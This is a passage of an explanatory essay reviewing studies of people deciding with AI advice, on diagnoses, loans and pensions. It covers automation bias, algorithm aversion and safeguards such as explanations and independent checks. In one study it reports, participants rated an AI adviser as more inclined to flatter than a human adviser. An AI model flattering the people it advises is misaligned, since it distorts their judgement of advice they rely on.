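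People working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This result is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. But the same researchers had found a similar pattern in their 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI. In that study, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone and 0.23 lower than the better of the two. People still didn't get the full benefit of AI in the later study, although AI had improved greatly by then.

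The 2024 analysis also found that combinations of people and AI performed worse mainly when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something, such as a text. Diagnosing a patient and approving a loan are both decisions.

### Trials with doctors

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written descriptions of patients and let half of the doctors use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

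Later trials have been more encouraging. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and scoring with 70 doctors but changed how the AI worked with them. The doctor and the AI analysed the case separately. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

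Among doctors who gave their own opinion first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12.

In a randomised study from April 2026, added to their paper *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 American general physicians to write treatment plans for cases that would normally go to a specialist. The doctors did better with GPT-5.4, a newer model, than without AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. The chat records show that this was because the doctors often left the AI's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of the AI's suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the AI's suggestions in those chats, so the doctors knew things that the AI had missed.

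People with less expertise gain the most from AI advice. In a trial with 68 medical students, 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with AI and 32.4% without, according to *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. A study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found that AI helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. AI advice can therefore be much more useful in a rural clinic than in a specialist hospital.

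All these trials used written cases, so someone had already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include, which is much of a doctor's work. This probably makes the AI look better compared with doctors than it would in a consulting room. On the other hand, the models in the trials are older than the best ones available in December 2026.

### A hundred patients

A simple example shows why a doctor with AI can end up between the doctor and the AI. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor working alone gets 80 right. The doctor sees the AI's answer and makes the decision. The number of correct diagnoses is then

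90 + (AI errors that the doctor corrects) − (correct AI answers that the doctor overrules).

To do better than the AI, the doctor must correct more errors than she introduces. That is hard because 90 of the AI's answers are right and only 10 are wrong. If she corrects half of the errors, she must overrule fewer than 5 of the 90 correct answers, since overruling 5 would only match the AI's accuracy.

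Suppose also that the doctor's mistakes are independent of the AI's, so she is right in 80% of the cases that the AI gets wrong. Then both are right for 72 patients, only the AI for 18, only the doctor for 8, and neither for 2. The table shows the results of different ways of using the advice.

| What the doctor does | AI errors corrected (of 10) | Correct AI answers overruled (of 90) | Correct diagnoses |
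|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 4 | 9 | 85 |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrules selectively | 6 | 3 | 93 |
| Always recognises who is right | 8 | 0 | 98 |

A doctor who can't tell whether she or the AI is right, and so tosses a coin, gets 85, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the AI. This is also the average pattern in the meta-analyses. The combination beats the AI only if she has some ability to recognise when the AI is wrong, which is a different skill from diagnosing patients.

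The total of 98 depends on the doctor and the AI making different mistakes. If the doctor is right about only 2 of the 10 patients whom the AI misdiagnoses, because the same cases are hard for both, perfect judgement would bring the total to 92. The AI can also end up correcting fewer of the doctor's errors if it sees her diagnoses first and repeats them. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases for overlap between the doctor's and the AI's diagnoses. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 3% of cases when the AI gave its opinion first, and in 48% when the doctor had already typed in her own answers.

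Better AI makes the doctor's task harder. If the AI is right in 99 cases out of 100 and the doctor is still right in 80, the AI is right in about 96% of the cases where only one of them is right. The doctor would then have to find the rare AI mistake among about twenty disagreements, most of which are caused by her own mistakes.

### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Advice can fail through automation bias, which lets the AI's errors pass unchecked, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's judgement even when it is better than a person's. In the example, automation bias makes the doctor correct fewer of the AI's errors, and algorithm aversion makes her overrule more of its correct answers.

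In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment with 1,621 people and found clear signs of automation bias. Participants saw an AI's answer with an explanation but could not discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, people who had seen its advice did worse than people who had not. They did better on the questions it got right, but achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement possible if they had always picked the better answer. For the doctor in the example, who makes 80 correct diagnoses on her own, that would mean 84 to 87 with the AI's advice.

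People did better when they could chat with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann also studied 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in a chat with an AI. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, and together they did better than either did alone. People improved by about 16 points even with a small model that scored only 39% by itself. Asking questions seems to help people find out what the AI can and can't answer correctly. But in the study by Wu and colleagues, doctors who sent the AI more messages did not write better plans.

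Dell’Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argued that people have less reason to pay attention when the AI is better, so a weaker AI may lead to better joint decisions. He tested this with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 CVs. Recruiters who trusted a strong AI too much judged the CVs less well.

Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people lose confidence in a forecasting program after seeing it make mistakes, even when it makes fewer than they do, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. In 2018 they found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect program if they could adjust its forecasts, even very slightly. Longoni and colleagues reported in 2019 that patients resisted medical AI because they thought it would overlook what was unusual about them, but that this resistance disappeared when the AI supported a doctor instead of replacing one. These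 results fit the Sber poll well, since they suggest that people will accept a good deal of AI as long as a person keeps some control.

Aversion is not universal. In experiments that Logg and colleagues published in 2019, people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference for chatbots. Participants discussed a charitable donation with an AI or another person, or got no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also as more inclined to flatter. Yet the donations of those who talked to the AI did not differ from those of the other groups, which suggests that people's opinion of an adviser can be a poor predictor of whether they follow its advice.

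Experts may be the most reluctant to follow algorithmic advice. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that algorithm aversion appears in 75% of studies of such advice and is strongest among people with high expertise. This complicates the usual safeguard of letting a senior specialist overrule the machine, because the people most likely to notice its errors are also the most likely to reject its correct advice.

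### Loans and savings

Lending allows a firmer test than written medical cases, because the lender eventually learns who repaid. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) describes a randomised experiment comparing car loans approved by a program with those approved by the usual human process. The program's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People and the program did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the program's advantage must have come from the riskier or more complicated ones.

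This result compares a program with people but doesn't show whether people could improve on the program's advice. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied that question in *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment with loan officers, and Lu explained the results in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The program was already very accurate, and disagreeing with it too often made the results worse. But officers who overruled it mainly when its stated reasons seemed to contradict each other did better than either the program or people alone. They approved more good borrowers whom the program would have refused, without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. These officers correspond to the row "overrules selectively" in the example.

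People also help when they have information that the program lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined small-business loans on which officers decided after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used "soft" information, which is hard to put into numbers, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the shop. They added less when their own interests differed from the lender's. *Second Opinions* examined LendingClub, an American lender that picks some borrowers at random for human review. Reviewers set higher interest rates for these borrowers than unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles received, and the increases predicted defaults that the AI had not foreseen.

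Savings are different because there is often no single right answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension pot among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw one of two AI recommendations, one cautious and one aggressive, and could change their choice. Most (81%) did, nearly all of them towards the advice, but on average they made only about half of the suggested change. Across all participants, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final portfolios.

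These people partly followed the AI's advice. Doing so didn't detectably improve their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, but it did change how much risk they took. The two recommendations came from two versions of GPT-4 that had received the same information. A saver's exposure to a stock market crash could therefore depend partly on which model her bank chose, even though she made the final decision herself.

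### Whether the safeguards improve decisions

In the Sber poll, people chose among four things that would raise their trust in AI. Experiments have tested rough equivalents of three of them, and what raises trust doesn't always improve decisions.

**Explanations**, which 25% chose, have mixed results. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments in which the AI explained its advice showed larger gains over people alone. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, and trials that vary only the explanation have had less favourable results. In the pension experiment, a short rationale did not detectably change how far people followed the advice. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses written by AI didn't significantly change how accurately people predicted incomes or repeat offences, or how often they accepted wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), reviewing earlier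 trials, notes that clinicians became less accurate when they received systematically biased recommendations, and that pictures showing what the AI had based its answer on did not remove the harm.

The kind of explanation an AI gives affects how well people use its advice. Radiologists did best when the AI set out its reasoning step by step, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a report on a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues. A list of possible diagnoses, a format that doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, seeing the program's reasons helped loan officers choose the right cases to disagree on, though it didn't make them disagree much more often. An explanation seems to help when people can check it against the facts of the case. An explanation that only makes the answer sound sensible can make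 decisions worse, because a fluent model can give good-sounding reasons for a wrong answer.

**A live specialist**, the first choice of 37% of respondents, can raise trust without raising accuracy. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large German savings bank and trained a program to predict whether personal loans would default. 27 of the bank's advisers saw the program's risk ratings before giving their own recommendations. They changed many of the program's recommendations, and their accuracy was 3 points lower than the program's, a difference that could be due to chance.

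The researchers then gave the advice to 137 customers who were deciding whether to invest in such loans. Customers followed it more closely if they knew that a banker had been involved. Also knowing that the banker had used AI made no significant difference. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice but did not convince them that it was better. The customers gained financially because the advice was good enough to be worth following, but the same comfort would have cost them money if the advice had been bad.

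A specialist's manner alone may produce some of this effect. In an experiment with 285 American adults, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) found that people preferred financial advice written in an expert's style even when they weren't told who wrote it. A chatbot can easily imitate that style, but survey respondents who wanted a live specialist presumably wanted more than a reassuring tone.

**Independent checks**, which 24% chose, have some good evidence behind them, though for a stronger version than the poll described. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained serious deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in tests, along with a red, amber or green light for each case, based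 on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

The published test result is close to what respondents chose, but Qazi and colleagues tested it together with the coloured light, so the two effects can't be separated. The light probably produced most of the benefit, because it warned doctors about particular patients. Knowing that an AI is right 90% of the time doesn't help a doctor find the other 10%. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate. With fewer errors to catch, the benefit would be smaller, and false warnings could lead doctors to overrule correct advice.

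No trial here tested the fourth safeguard, openness by developers about how their models work.

### Loss of skill

A doctor can correct the AI only if she could have recognised the problem herself. If she uses AI every day, she may gradually lose that ability. This loss develops more slowly than automation bias, and most experiments are too short to detect it. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their results don't show how working with AI affects people's skills over time.

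The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a large drop for experienced doctors. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

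In the example of the hundred patients, suppose the doctor's own accuracy falls from 80 to 70. If she always accepts the AI's answer, the total stays at 90, and nobody notices. The loss appears when the system is down or when a patient is of a kind the AI handles badly. A hospital could detect it earlier by having doctors regularly diagnose some cases without AI and comparing their results over the years.

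People can also learn from working with AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the poor results in the 2024 meta-analysis arose partly because human learning received too little attention. A doctor who later finds out which of her corrections were right will plausibly get better at choosing them. Loan officers can learn this from repayments, though they never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In clinics, somebody would have to collect the outcomes and send them to the doctor, since a patient may go elsewhere.

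### Reasons other than accuracy

Besides accuracy, responsibility is a reason to want a person to decide. A patient who suffers from a wrong diagnosis wants somebody to answer for it, and a program can't pay compensation or lose a licence. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) describes a "responsibility gap", in which so many people and systems contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is at fault. Naming a doctor as the decision-maker closes the gap, at least formally.

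Bearing full responsibility doesn't seem to make doctors more careful. Liu and Wu gave 96 Chinese doctors ten cases and advice from GPT-5.2. Doctors who had read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right, against 59.2% in a group with no such rule. Doctors who shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6%, though with only 24 doctors in each group, the lower score could be due to chance. Doctors did best, at 71.7%, when they were reminded of their responsibility as they disagreed with the AI. Such reminders may lose their effect once doctors have seen hundreds of them.

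Responsibility is a separate reason to have a human decide, but it is a poor substitute for accuracy. Holding a doctor responsible can also be unfair. If she has five minutes per patient and no realistic chance of finding the AI's errors, signing off on the decision mainly makes her the person the patient will sue.

Another reason is the right to contest a decision. A refused borrower may have a good explanation for a missed payment, and she needs somebody who can listen to it and change the result. A bank could provide this without having a person approve every loan, by letting the program decide and having an employee reconsider the cases in which the customer objects. The employee would then spend her time on applicants with new information, where people add the most. But many customers won't object, because they don't know they can or they assume the computer must be right. This arrangement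 also wouldn't satisfy those among the 80% who want a person to decide in the first place.

Personal values are the best reason for people to make many medical and financial decisions themselves, since even a correct prediction doesn't determine whether an operation is worth it to an elderly patient. The Korean employees who moved only halfway towards the recommended portfolio may likewise have known how much risk they could bear. This argument supports letting the patient or saver decide. It is not a reason for a doctor or banker to decide for them, except that a good one will ask what they want.

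The counterargument is that giving humans the final say can lead to deaths or financial losses. Epocrates raises the possibility that supervision by doctors sometimes lowers accuracy. In the example, the doctor who tosses a coin gets five more diagnoses wrong than the AI would. At that rate, a health system with 10,000 such patients a year would misdiagnose 500 more people, most of whom would probably rather have had the right diagnosis than somebody to blame. Wu and colleagues make a related point when they ask "compared with what?" In their cases, doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm 37% of the time, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems they tested. A patient who waits months for a specialist is closer to receiving no care than to having an ideal consultation.

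This reply is convincing for decisions that have a right answer, if the AI has proved more accurate on the same kind of cases and the person has no further information. Reading a routine scan may meet these conditions. But accuracy on written cases isn't enough proof, because all the models in Wu and colleagues' study did worse after changes to case details that shouldn't have affected the advice. Results also depend heavily on which system a hospital buys, as the range from 2.9% to 24.6% shows.

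People and AI can divide the work, rather than having AI advise on everything or automate everything. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations in which each handled different parts of a task did better, although that doesn't prove that the division was the cause. The 13% in the Sber poll who would leave simple tasks to AI and complex ones to people favored a similar division. The car loan experiment suggests that complexity is the wrong basis for the division, since the program did best on the loans that were not simple. The small-business loans suggest a better basis, which is whether the person has relevant information that the program lacks.
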